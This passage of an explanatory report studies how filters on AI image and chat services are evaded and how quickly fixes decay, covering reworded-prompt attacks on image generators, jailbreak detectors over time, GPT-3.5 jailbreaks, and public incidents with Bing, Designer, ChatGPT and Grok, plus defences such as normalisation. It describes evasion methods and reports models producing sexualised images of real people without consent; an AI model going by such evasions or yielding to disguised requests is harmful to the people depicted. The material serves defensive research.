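White Circle sells AI security, so it benefits from results that make AI services look insecure. It is also calling for mandatory testing by independent third parties. Its own staff labelled the pictures. The company plans to release its testing software but withhold the unsafe pictures and the prompts that worked, so others will be able to repeat the experiment but not re-examine the original successes. According to Infobae, White Circle shared its results with some AI companies through personal contacts. Watson reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially replied when the technology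 site Ars Technica asked about the findings.

### Pictures of politicians

An attempt to generate a fake picture of a politician succeeds only if the generator draws the forbidden scene and viewers recognise the person. *PC²* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks failed because of the second requirement. Prompts that described the politician only vaguely got through but produced pictures of nobody in particular, and when a prompt gave enough detail to identify the person, the service usually worked out who was meant and refused.

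The researchers wrote 240 prompts for misleading pictures of 36 public figures, such as a head of state holding an extremist flag. In November 2025, they submitted these through ChatGPT's website, using OpenAI's gpt-image-1 generator with three language models handling the requests. Their attack reworded each prompt so that the generator could still reconstruct the scene but the filter usually did not.

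| Language model | Plain English | Reworded | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 86.25% | 207 of 240 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 68.33% | 164 of 240 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 76.25% | 183 of 240 |

All three tests used the same generator, so the differences come from the language model and the filters around it. GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-5, but the gap is small enough that it might be chance.

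Testing with only existing attacks would have made the filters look much stronger. On the 121 prompts that involved objects such as flags, the best of three earlier attacks succeeded 8.26% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 87.60% for the new one. According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, a version of the new attack that made its choices at random succeeded less than 32% of the time on every model.

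Choi and colleagues also tested defences. Converting each prompt to a standard form before filtering cut the attacks' success rate to between 14% and 18%. Combining this with an image check for political content cut the rate from 86% to 11%. A strict instruction to the language model stopped every attack, but Help Net Security reports that in some cases it also made the system reject every harmless political request in the test.

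The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI has since released newer generators. The rates from November 2025 therefore apply to a system that most users no longer use.

### Have the filters improved since 2023?

The 43 queries per success on DALL-E 2 and the 138 calls on GPT-Image-2 are not directly comparable because the tests differed in two ways. In 2023, a prompt counted as a success if it got past the filter, and no one had to check what the picture showed. In 2026, people had to see an explicit violation, a stricter test that makes the newer service look better. However, the 2023 program had to obtain 200 particular pictures, while RISE could pursue whatever scenes proved easiest, which makes the newer service look worse. The published figures don't show which effect is larger, so they can't establish that filters became about three times as strong.

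SneakyPrompt gives firmer evidence because researchers ran the same attack on DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, with prompts from the same collection. It got past the filter for 57.15% of the prompts on DALL-E 2 and for none on DALL-E 3. OpenAI's later safeguards stop that kind of attack, but RISE showed on DALL-E 3 that they don't stop newer kinds.

The RISE results can also be compared across models, because one team used the same method and standard throughout. For nudity on OpenAI's models, the success rate fell from 13.3% on DALL-E 3 to 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, then rose to 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The newest model is still harder to evade than DALL-E 3, which dates from 2023. For violence and self-injury, GPT-Image-2 had higher rates than DALL-E 3, but the language model changed between those tests, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

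These tests don't measure how often ordinary users obtain forbidden pictures, since most people don't run automated searches with thousands of calls. The section "How long have fixes on public image services held?" covers incidents among the public. A determined attacker with the right software can obtain a good number of forbidden pictures even at a low success rate. At GPT-Image-2's verified rate of 3.27%, 1,500 calls cover 500 prompts and yield about 16 successes.

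## How fast does a frozen filter lose its value?

A text filter can lose much of its value without anyone attacking it directly, if users drift towards wordings it already misses. An operator therefore can't work out how soon a new filter will need updating just by counting an attacker's attempts.

### Two clocks

One thing to measure is how long a particular evasive wording keeps working. Suppose a forum bans advertising for discounts but has left "half price" off its keyword list. "All watches at half price, order today" will pass until the forum adds "half price" to the list.

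The other measure is how long an unchanged filter keeps working on the traffic it faces. Suppose the list misses forbidden advertisements that say "half price" and catches all the others. If 5 of every 100 use that phrase in January and 60 do in June, the unchanged list blocks 95% of forbidden advertisements in January and 40% in June.

A short formula connects the two. If *q*(*w*,*t*) is the share of forbidden texts that use wording *w* at time *t*, and *m*(*w*) is 1 if the filter passes that wording and 0 if it doesn't, then the share of forbidden texts that the filter misses is

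*M*(*t*) = Σ *q*(*w*,*t*) · *m*(*w*), over all wordings *w*.

In a frozen filter, *m*(*w*) never changes, so the miss rate rises only when users switch to wordings that get past the filter. An evasion, whether new or old, therefore does little damage until many people use it.

### Nine months with a frozen detector

Researchers rarely get to see a company's traffic, so it is hard to measure how fast a frozen filter loses its value. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed some chatbot traffic in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse, and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The dataset does not cover image prompts, which may change faster or more slowly.

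Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users posted them and voted on whether they worked. From 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers recovered the votes for 76 jailbreaks, each a reusable text with a gap for the harmful request. They then simulated which jailbreaks people would have used each day. Novices picked a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, since popular ones are easy to find. Experienced users picked in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day, split evenly on average between the two kinds of user, which gave 3,000 prompts. The other 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked those by hand.

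The formula uses votes to stand in for *q*(*w*,*t*), which is reasonable, but nobody has checked this guess against the traffic of a real service. The researchers also dated each jailbreak from the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the period when only a few people knew about it.

One detector, a small language model, was trained on the first month and then frozen. A second detector started the same way but was retrained every week. The table gives the share of jailbreaks each one missed at two threshold settings.

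| Detector | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Missed, whole period | Missed, last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Frozen | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The frozen detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks soon after training and 5.5% nine months later. An operator who needed to block 99% of jailbreaks would have had to replace it before the end of the year, while one who needed to block only 90% could have kept it. These figures are approximate. Over ten runs, the frozen detector's average for the whole period varied by about two percentage points either way, and the researchers measured the last month only once.

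Retraining took little effort because the detector labelled the new prompts itself, without human checking. Retraining monthly instead of weekly gave the same result in the last month. Self-labelling worked only because the detector started out accurate, since a detector retrained on its own labels learns to treat the jailbreaks it missed as harmless. When the researchers started the detector with one week of human-labelled prompts instead of a month's, and retrained it on its own labels every two months, it caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the same share as a frozen detector. Retrained on human labels on the same schedule, it caught 99.6%.

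A filter under direct attack would probably lose its value faster. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it, and the people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past a chatbot's own refusals. Their jailbreaks also changed gradually. Even the regularly retrained detector caught only 9% of 1,600 prompts from one kind of machine-generated jailbreak that was absent from the data, and 12% of 1,200 from another. More than a year later, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still describes handling new strategies as an important challenge for deployed filters.

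### Ageing without an opponent

Filters for online comments lose accuracy even when most commenters aren't trying to evade them. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied 256,173 comments sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which professional moderators had rejected 16,850. The researchers split the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each period and tested it on the others. Performance fell as the training data aged, and fell sharply when classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic were tested on comments written during it. The classifiers used the frequencies of words and word pairs, so a sudden change of topic would have hurt their accuracy more than that of a modern language model.

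Justen and colleagues also describe an Italian study of two models for detecting abusive Twitter posts, both trained on posts written between 2015 and 2017. Over six months of tests, from September 2018 to February 2019, their F1 scores fell by 0.227 and 0.284. This decline is far steeper than the jailbreak detector's, but the two aren't directly comparable because F1 also counts false positives. According to *HALTT* (2026), studies of hate-speech classifiers consistently find sharp drops in performance on text written long after the training data.

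A policy change can also make a filter outdated immediately. If the forum decides to allow clearance sales, its frozen filter will start misjudging posts it used to judge correctly, even if users write the same things as before. Researchers call both kinds of change concept drift, but they distinguish changes in the incoming texts from changes in which texts are forbidden.

Published accuracy figures usually don't show how a filter's performance declines over time. Researchers tend to set aside a random part of their collection for testing, so the test texts come from the same months as the training texts, and the resulting figure roughly reflects how the filter performs on its first day. Justen and colleagues found that this method overestimates how well a classifier will do on future comments.

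### How long did public jailbreaks keep working?

The best evidence on the other timescale comes from three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreaks shared online and grouped them by similar wording. The study took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and 129 prompts from smaller ones. It combined each of the 55 prompts from the large groups with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI restricted, and asked every question five times. An attempt counted as a success if the reply answered the question.

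| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | 55 prompts from large groups | 129 prompts from smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Little changed between March and June. By November, 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9%) succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. But three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

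The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside one of the blocked jailbreak prompts. Forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak still succeeded as often as before. That rate was high because GPT-3.5 readily answered questions on some restricted subjects, such as political lobbying. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Whatever it was, it evidently reacted to the wording of the jailbreaks and did not change how the model handled the underlying subjects.

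The oldest of the large groups first appeared on January 8, 2023. If its early prompts behaved like the average, they worked for at least five months and stopped working within ten. These were popular jailbreaks, though, and popular ones are presumably those that kept working. About nine in ten of the 131 groups were small, and people shared their prompts for only 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the large groups. Those figures measure how long people shared a jailbreak, which may differ from how long it worked.

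The fix was also narrow. When the researchers reworded the 55 prompts automatically, average success against the November version rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. A prompt needed seven to ten rewordings on average to beat its earlier rate. The old wordings had mostly stopped working, but many close variants still worked, though never often enough to bring the average back to its June level.

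OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 several times, and these tests concern a chatbot's refusals rather than a separate text filter. The section "How long have fixes on public image services held?" gives dated cases from image companies.

Shen and colleagues found that some users of the chat platform Discord explicitly asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so an operator who watched only public sites would have learned of it more than three months late.

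### When users respell a banned word

A keyword list ages especially visibly because people can see which word is blocked and change its spelling. By May 2012, Instagram had announced plans to limit posts that encourage eating disorders, and it later restricted some of the hashtags people used to find them. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied the community that used these hashtags and found that its members had adopted altered spellings, which the researchers call lexical variants.

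According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's own account of the research, Instagram's word bans resulted in more content for users to view and engage with. Posts under the altered spellings also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than those of the larger community. The account's full title also claims that the bans made things worse, but this is hard to establish from posts alone because the people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most committed or the most unwell.

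In a follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. In the formula, *q*(*w*,*t*) was moving towards wordings that a list of the original hashtags would miss. An operator can add each new spelling to the list, but users can see that it has been added.

The researchers at Georgia Tech suggested leaving the hashtags searchable and showing anyone who selected them links to organisations that offer help. That gives users less reason to invent a new spelling. This wouldn't work for an operator who must keep the content off the platform.

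### How much of the time is a filter open?

Most operators do update their filters, so in practice the two clocks take turns. A simple model shows how much the speed of the updates matters. Suppose that a new evasion appears on average *U* days after each fix and that the operator takes *D* days on average to close it. The filter is then open, meaning that somebody has a wording that gets through, for a share of the time equal to

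*D* / (*U* + *D*).

If users find a new evasion an average of 10 days after the last fix, and each evasion takes three days to close, the filter is open 3/13 of the time, or about 23%. Closing each evasion in one day reduces that to 1/11, or about 9%. Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the time to a fix helps exactly as much as doubling the time users take to find an evasion. A frozen filter is never fixed, so it stays open from the first evasion onwards, which in this example comes after 10 days on average.

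In the model, evasions come one at a time, each fix closes the hole completely, and a filter is either open or closed. The time to a fix starts when the evasion appears, even if the operator has not noticed it.

Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company, has published figures for a filter that screens its customers' chatbot traffic. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that staff used to need from a few days to a couple of weeks to handle each new threat, and could handle three or four a month. Since April 2026, an automated system has written the training examples, retrained the filter and checked the result. A cycle now takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over.

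Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days, so they can easily overlap. If they arrive independently of one another at a rate of *λ* per day, and each stays open for *D* days on average, the share of time with at least one open is

1 − e^(−*λD*).

| Time to close each threat | Share of time with at least one open |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 15% |
| 24 hours | 22% |
| 3 days | 53% |
| 14 days | 97% |

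These percentages are calculated from the company's figures, not measured. Even the longer times in the table make the old process look better than it was. A team that can handle three or four threats a month while seven or eight arrive falls behind by about four every month, so its filter soon always has gaps. But the automated system may have found threats that the staff used to overlook, so the staff may have faced fewer than seven or eight a month.

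The 16-to-24-hour cycle probably also leaves out part of the exposure, because the system starts only after Sangfor's staff have confirmed a threat and collected at least 30 examples of it. By then the filter has been missing such texts for some time. When threats look like ordinary traffic, Ming and colleagues say the company mostly finds out from customer complaints.

Fixes are rarely complete. After OpenAI's update to GPT-3.5, a few old jailbreaks still worked and about ten rewordings improved many of the others, so the next evasion could follow within minutes instead of ten days. A fix can also undo an earlier one. In the spam game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, the filter lost what it had learned about the words the spammer had stopped using each time it was retrained.

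For an operator mainly worried about copiers, a quick fix is worth more than the open-time formula suggests, because the formula treats a filter as simply open or closed. A wording that three people know does far less harm than one that thousands have copied, and copying takes time. In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Suppose that the number of daily users of a wording grows steadily from zero. The total number of uses before a fix after *D* days is then proportional to *D*², so closing the hole in one day instead of three removes eight-ninths of the uses but only two-thirds of the open time. The section "What slows evasion, and what does it cost?" covers other remedies.

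### What does a frozen filter still stop?

A filter still blocks people who don't try to get past it, even after determined users have found a way around it. In the March version of GPT-3.5, the best jailbreak succeeded on every question about illegal activity, while only 5.3% of the same questions succeeded when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak.

Separate filters show the same gap. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o caught most unaltered abusive sentences but hardly any of those written in the most readable disguise. Zhang and colleagues' keyword list stopped a much larger share of unaltered image prompts than of reworded ones.

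The value of that protection depends on how many forbidden requests are undisguised. Piet and colleagues' work on jailbreaks over time provides some evidence. While preparing their harmless prompts, they ran a large public collection of real chatbot conversations through an open model and used OpenAI's moderation model to flag the toxic answers. They read the 1,200 prompts behind those answers and found only 54 jailbreaks, or 4.5%.

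The other 95.5% included some innocent prompts that the moderation model had flagged by mistake, and the jailbreak count excluded attempts that failed against the open model. People's behaviour also depends on the service. Someone who gets an answer to a plain request has no reason to disguise it, but might start rewording after a refusal. Users of image generators may also behave differently. Still, the figure suggests that disguised requests were a small minority on that service.

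Suppose a frozen filter catches 90% of plainly worded forbidden requests and none of the disguised ones. If 95% of forbidden requests are plainly worded, the filter still blocks 85.5% of the total. If half are disguised, it blocks 45%.

A service may end up in the second case if copying gets easier. Most people who share jailbreaks aren't specialists. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that shared them, and 79% did so only once. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied about three-quarters of the new jailbreaks, and some users had begun to offer chatbots packaged with a jailbreak. A casual user of such a package gets past the filter without rewording anything.

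As more users disguise forbidden prompts, a frozen filter catches fewer of them but wrongly blocks just as many harmless ones. In the service from the first section, one prompt in 1,000 is forbidden and the filter blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It makes about 12 wrongful blocks for every correct one when 5% of the forbidden prompts are disguised, and about 22 when half are.

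## How long have fixes on public image services held?

When news outlets report a way around an image service's filters, the company usually changes something, and reporters and users then try again. The dates of those changes and retests give a rough idea of how long a fix lasts in public use, but few of the dates are complete. In this section, an interval is "exact" if the sources date both ends to the day, "bounded" if they only limit its length, and "unknown" otherwise.

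### The word "Disney" on Bing

People had used Microsoft's Bing Image Creator since at least May 2023 to make fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos. That October, pictures imitating a Pixar film about Hitler and the Holocaust went viral. In November, Bing began to block prompts containing the word "Disney". The technology news site 404 Media cites a Financial Times article from that month, in which a person familiar with Disney's approach said the company had reported copyright concerns. According to the same article, Bing then allowed the word again but no longer drew the logo accurately.

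A 404 Media reporter tested the service on the Monday. At first, Bing blocked the word "Disney" but accepted a prompt that described the studio without naming it, and drew a slightly blurry logo. A few minutes later, it accepted the word too and drew perfect logos every time. The rules changed several times while the reporter was writing the article.

The block came about six months after the first misuse the article mentions and was evaded within a few days. The reporter doesn't say how many wordings that took. Microsoft didn't immediately answer questions, so it isn't clear whether it lifted the block on purpose. It had a reason to, because blocking the word "Disney" also blocks harmless requests, such as one for a family at Disneyland.

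### Designer and the daily contests

In late January 2024, fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced them to the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel, where people were using another Microsoft image tool, Designer, to make sexual pictures of celebrities. The users reportedly got past Designer's text filter by disguising the names and avoiding openly sexual words.

404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was investigating on the Friday of the week the story came out. Designer had new protections by the following week, so the fix took less than two weeks, and probably a few days.

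For weeks before Microsoft's fix, 4chan users had held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, according to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes the goal as sexual pictures of prominent women such as singers and politicians. Anyone who read the threads could copy the winning entries.

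Microsoft disputed part of this account. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, the company said that its filters for explicit content had been running and that it had "found no evidence that they were bypassed so far". It had also failed to reproduce the pictures, but it strengthened its text filtering as a precaution. 404 Media's report is compatible with the filters having been running, because a running filter can still pass a reworded prompt. Microsoft's failure to reproduce the pictures is harder to explain, though its staff may have tried different wordings, or some of the pictures may have come from another service.

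These reports don't show how long the fix held. 404 Media confirmed that the known loopholes had closed, but it checked only old wordings, soon after the change. People who had been competing every day to find new wordings were likely to keep looking.

### ChatGPT in 2026

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, reported two weaknesses in ChatGPT's image generation within a few months. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard found the first on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published its findings on February 19. Users could get pictures of fictitious and real people in sexualised positions.

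OpenAI said it had fixed this. In June, Mindgard's researchers said an alternative approach still worked, and they showed the BBC a new picture made with it. The date of the fix is unknown. If it came after Mindgard's report, it was less than five months old when the researchers demonstrated the alternative, which may have worked all along. OpenAI also released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April. It says the new model's safeguards are built on the same foundations as the previous version's, with some additions, but outsiders can't tell whether every earlier fix carried over.

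The second weakness began with a popular prompt that people were using to get odd, humorous pictures. Mindgard found that after small changes to the wording, ChatGPT produced graphic sexual and violent pictures, although the prompt didn't specify a subject. BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* and Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* give this sequence:

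- In May, Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI and received only an automated reply.
- The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, and say that the block was easy to get around.
- After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced additional safeguards against "this type of prompt". The researchers made further small changes and again obtained forbidden pictures.
- On July 14, Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, because minor variations continued to work.

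The BBC published its article on June 18, so the additional safeguards came at most seven weeks after Mindgard's first report. A new wording had already got past them by the time the article appeared. The BBC doesn't say when it contacted OpenAI, so it is unclear exactly how long the safeguards held, but it was less than seven weeks and probably a matter of days.

Mindgard suspects OpenAI only put a simple classifier in front of the model. The BBC understands that OpenAI was also rolling out protections that encourage the model itself not to draw anything in response to the prompt, which would go beyond a text filter. OpenAI didn't deny that the pictures were real. It said it has several layers of protection and combines automated systems with human review. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, didn't publish a success rate, so its account shows that variants worked but not how often.

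### Why two retests can disagree

Mindgard found on June 11 that the same prompt worked on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). It notified the company the next day and again got an automated reply. A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a video from the researchers showed the prompt still working the previous weekend. But when Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually produce a forbidden picture.

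Both results can be correct if the prompt works only some of the time. A reporter who stops after a few refusals can wrongly conclude that the filter always blocks the prompt, and a researcher who shows one success on video may have needed many tries.

It is also unclear how many of these pictures Grok was supposed to block, because SpaceXAI warns users in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse requests may lead to sexual or violent responses.

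### What xAI restricted in January 2026

Grok had already been involved in a much larger case, which began in late December 2025, when users of X asked its public account to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok created and posted at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women. Plain requests worked at first, so users had little to evade.

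The problem was public by January 3, when *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards". X first limited image editing through that account to paying subscribers. On January 14, two to three weeks after the spread of sexualized images began, it announced wider measures. The table lists these steps and two later disclosures by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

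| Restriction | Kind | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | Filter on content | The public Grok account, for all users |
| Image tools for paying subscribers only | Limit on accounts | The public Grok account |
| No pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing where the law forbids them | Filter on content, limited by region | The public account and the Grok tab on X |
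| No pictures of real people in revealing clothing | Filter on content | The standalone Grok app and website |
| No pornographic pictures for UK internet addresses | Filter on content, limited by region | The standalone Grok app and website |

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports X's statement, which called the first measure "technological" without saying whether it checked the request, the finished picture or both. The measure evidently depended at least partly on wording, because Quartz reports that The Verge, another news site, tried the updated system and found that it sometimes accepted a reworded request when it might refuse the direct one. The Quartz article appeared in the same month as the measure, so the filter withstood rewording for 17 days at most.

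The subscription rule was easier to avoid. The day after the announcement, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*, a free account could still generate pictures through the Grok tab on X. The standalone website also produced a picture of Musk in a bikini. The testers didn't have to reword anything, because they used routes that the subscription rule and the new editing block didn't cover. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts three variants of Grok, and a measure that covers one doesn't change the others.

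### Retests of Grok

Reuters ran the largest published retest. For *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses. In many prompts, they said that the person hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the counts.

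| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters couldn't determine whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If nothing had changed, a standard comparison of the two shares would still show a gap this large about one time in ten, so the figures are weak evidence of improvement. Of the 24 requests that didn't produce a sexualised picture, Grok called only seven inappropriate. For others, it didn't respond, returned a generic error or produced a picture of someone else, and the reporters couldn't always tell why.

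These were mostly plain requests, so the test shows where the restrictions applied rather than how well they resisted rewording. Grok's public account, the main target of the January measures, was producing fewer sexualised pictures when Reuters published on February 3, so the reduction there had lasted about three weeks. WIRED found a similar divide between the services. In its article *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*, Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics says his team could generate nudity on the standalone website in ways that it couldn't on X, while some users complained that they could no longer make what they used to.

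In later tests, The Verge found that Grok still readily undressed men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* notes that the standalone website did so without requiring an account. ABP Live's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Still Undressing Men* reports that Grok refused some requests but fulfilled many on the first or second try, and that it often refused to make edits to pictures of women that it would make to pictures of men.

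Sexualised pictures also continued to appear in public. According to NewsX, an NBC News review found dozens posted on X within a month, well after the January measures. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised depictions of prominent women, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to use veiled descriptions instead of direct requests, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. Comparing the dozens in the NBC News review with the estimated total of 1.8 million doesn't measure the effect of the fix, because the review counted only the pictures reporters happened to find.

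xAI has not given its own account of these results. It answered Reuters' questions with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and neither it nor X said what had changed between the two batches of prompts. Musk maintains that Grok stopped making sexualised pictures of people without their consent.

### The intervals side by side

| Case | From public report or misuse to company action | From the fix to the first reported success |
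|---|---|---|
| Bing, "Disney" | About six months (bounded) | At most a few days (bounded) |
| Designer | Less than two weeks (bounded) | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, sexualised poses | Unknown | Less than five months (bounded) |
| ChatGPT, popular prompt | At most seven weeks to the June safeguards (bounded) | Less than seven weeks, probably days (bounded) |
| Grok, reworded requests | Two to three weeks (bounded) | At most 17 days (bounded) |
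| Grok, other routes | Two to three weeks (bounded) | One day (exact) |

For the popular ChatGPT prompt, the first column starts with Mindgard's private report. The only exact interval is for the routes that the new editing block on Grok's public account left open. The upper limits in the last column depend on when somebody happened to retest and publish, so a new wording may have worked within minutes of a fix that the table lists at 17 days.

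### Which fixes never make the news?

These cases are a poor sample of all fixes, because fixes that held are mostly missing from the record. A company that notices an evasion in its own logs, blocks it and hears no more about it has no reason to issue a statement, and reporters have little to write about. Ofcom may have disclosed two such fixes in October 2026, when it revealed that xAI had restricted the standalone Grok service in January after discussions with the regulator and had since blocked pornographic pictures for UK users. Ofcom gives no exact date or test results for the January change, so it's unclear whether the reporters' successes on the standalone website came before or after it. The UK block may be working well, but Ofcom says only that it will keep monitoring it.

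The published cases also leave out evasions that nobody reported. The 4chan contests ran for weeks before a famous victim brought them to wide attention, and people who keep a wording to themselves are even less likely to appear in the news. Missing these evasions makes evasion look rarer than it is, while missing the fixes that held makes fixes look less durable than they are. The number of missing cases of each kind is unknown, so nobody can calculate from the published ones how long a fix lasts on average.

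The companies could supply the missing figures by publishing how much forbidden content got through each week before and after a change, but none of the four cases includes such data. Risk assessments required by law can also be uninformative. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act didn't mention Grok as a risk.

### What the bias can't explain

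Reporters documented that on Bing, ChatGPT and Grok, somebody found a wording that got past a fix within days or weeks. These cases show that a fix announced after a scandal can't be relied on to hold for months. They don't show that most fixes fail so soon, because selective reporting can exaggerate how often fixes fail. However, researchers who attacked some of the same companies' image tools in laboratory tests also found gaps that no newspaper had pointed out.

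In most of the published failures, the original wording stayed blocked. On ChatGPT, small changes to a blocked prompt got past the new safeguards, much as rewording revived some of the jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked in GPT-3.5. On Designer, the known wordings stopped working. An old prompt that worked again unchanged would have made a better news story, so the shortage of such stories suggests that companies usually manage to block the exact wording. Bing is the exception, since the blocked word itself became usable again within minutes.

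A company can stop plain requests if its fix covers the whole service. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. But that month, Mindgard already had a method for making ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures of real people.

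## What slows evasion, and what does it cost?

An operator can lower the chance that any one attempt gets past the filter, limit how many useful attempts a user can make, or shorten the time a successful wording keeps working. Every remedy has a drawback, usually more computing, more staff time or more wrongful blocks.

### Cleaning up the text first

Normalisation converts a text to a standard form before the filter reads it. The simplest kind uses fixed rules to replace unusual characters with ordinary ones, remove stray spacing and correct spelling. If the forum that bans advertising for discounts normalises its posts, the keyword "discount" also catches every misspelling that the rules can undo. The rules need very little computing power, but they can garble harmless text, such as surnames and product names that look like misspellings. They also don't help the filter catch "half price",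 because it is already spelled correctly.

A language model can undo word swaps as well as altered spellings. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues trained one to restore disguised texts, using examples from an automated attack that swaps words. They put this rewriter in front of classifiers that either sorted news articles by topic or judged whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. They then ran the attack with no limit on queries and counted a success whenever the classifier changed to a wrong label.

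| | No defence | Adversarial training | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: attack success | 95.2% | 94.3% | 76.0% |
| Film reviews: mean queries | 95 | 92 | 137 |
| Film reviews: accuracy on unaltered text | 92.4% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 news articles: attack success | 81.8% | 80.9% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 news articles: mean queries | 334 | 379 | 520 |
| 1,000 news articles: accuracy on unaltered text | 94.9% | 94.1% | 94.7% |

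The rewriter helped far more with the news articles than with the film sentences, perhaps because the articles are longer (44 words on average, compared with nine), so more of the original text survives an attack. It also gave some protection against attacks it wasn't trained on. For example, it reduced the success rate of a letter-changing attack on the news articles from 61.1% to 50.3%.

The main drawback was speed. Each text took 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrained the classifier instead. The rewriter is also a language model, so attackers could try to fool it too. The classifiers used the outdated BERT, and neither task was moderation, so the figures are only a rough guide to current filters. Normalisation did help, however, when Choi and colleagues more recently tested it against their own attack for making pictures of politicians.

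On an image service, the generator should also receive the normalised prompt. Otherwise the filter approves one text and the generator draws another.

### Training on disguised texts

Adversarial training on manipulated texts teaches a classifier to score a text and its disguised version alike. In their work on search models, Tamber and colleagues did this for most manipulations by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss *L*₀:

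*L* = *L*₀ + *w* · max(0, *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*))²,

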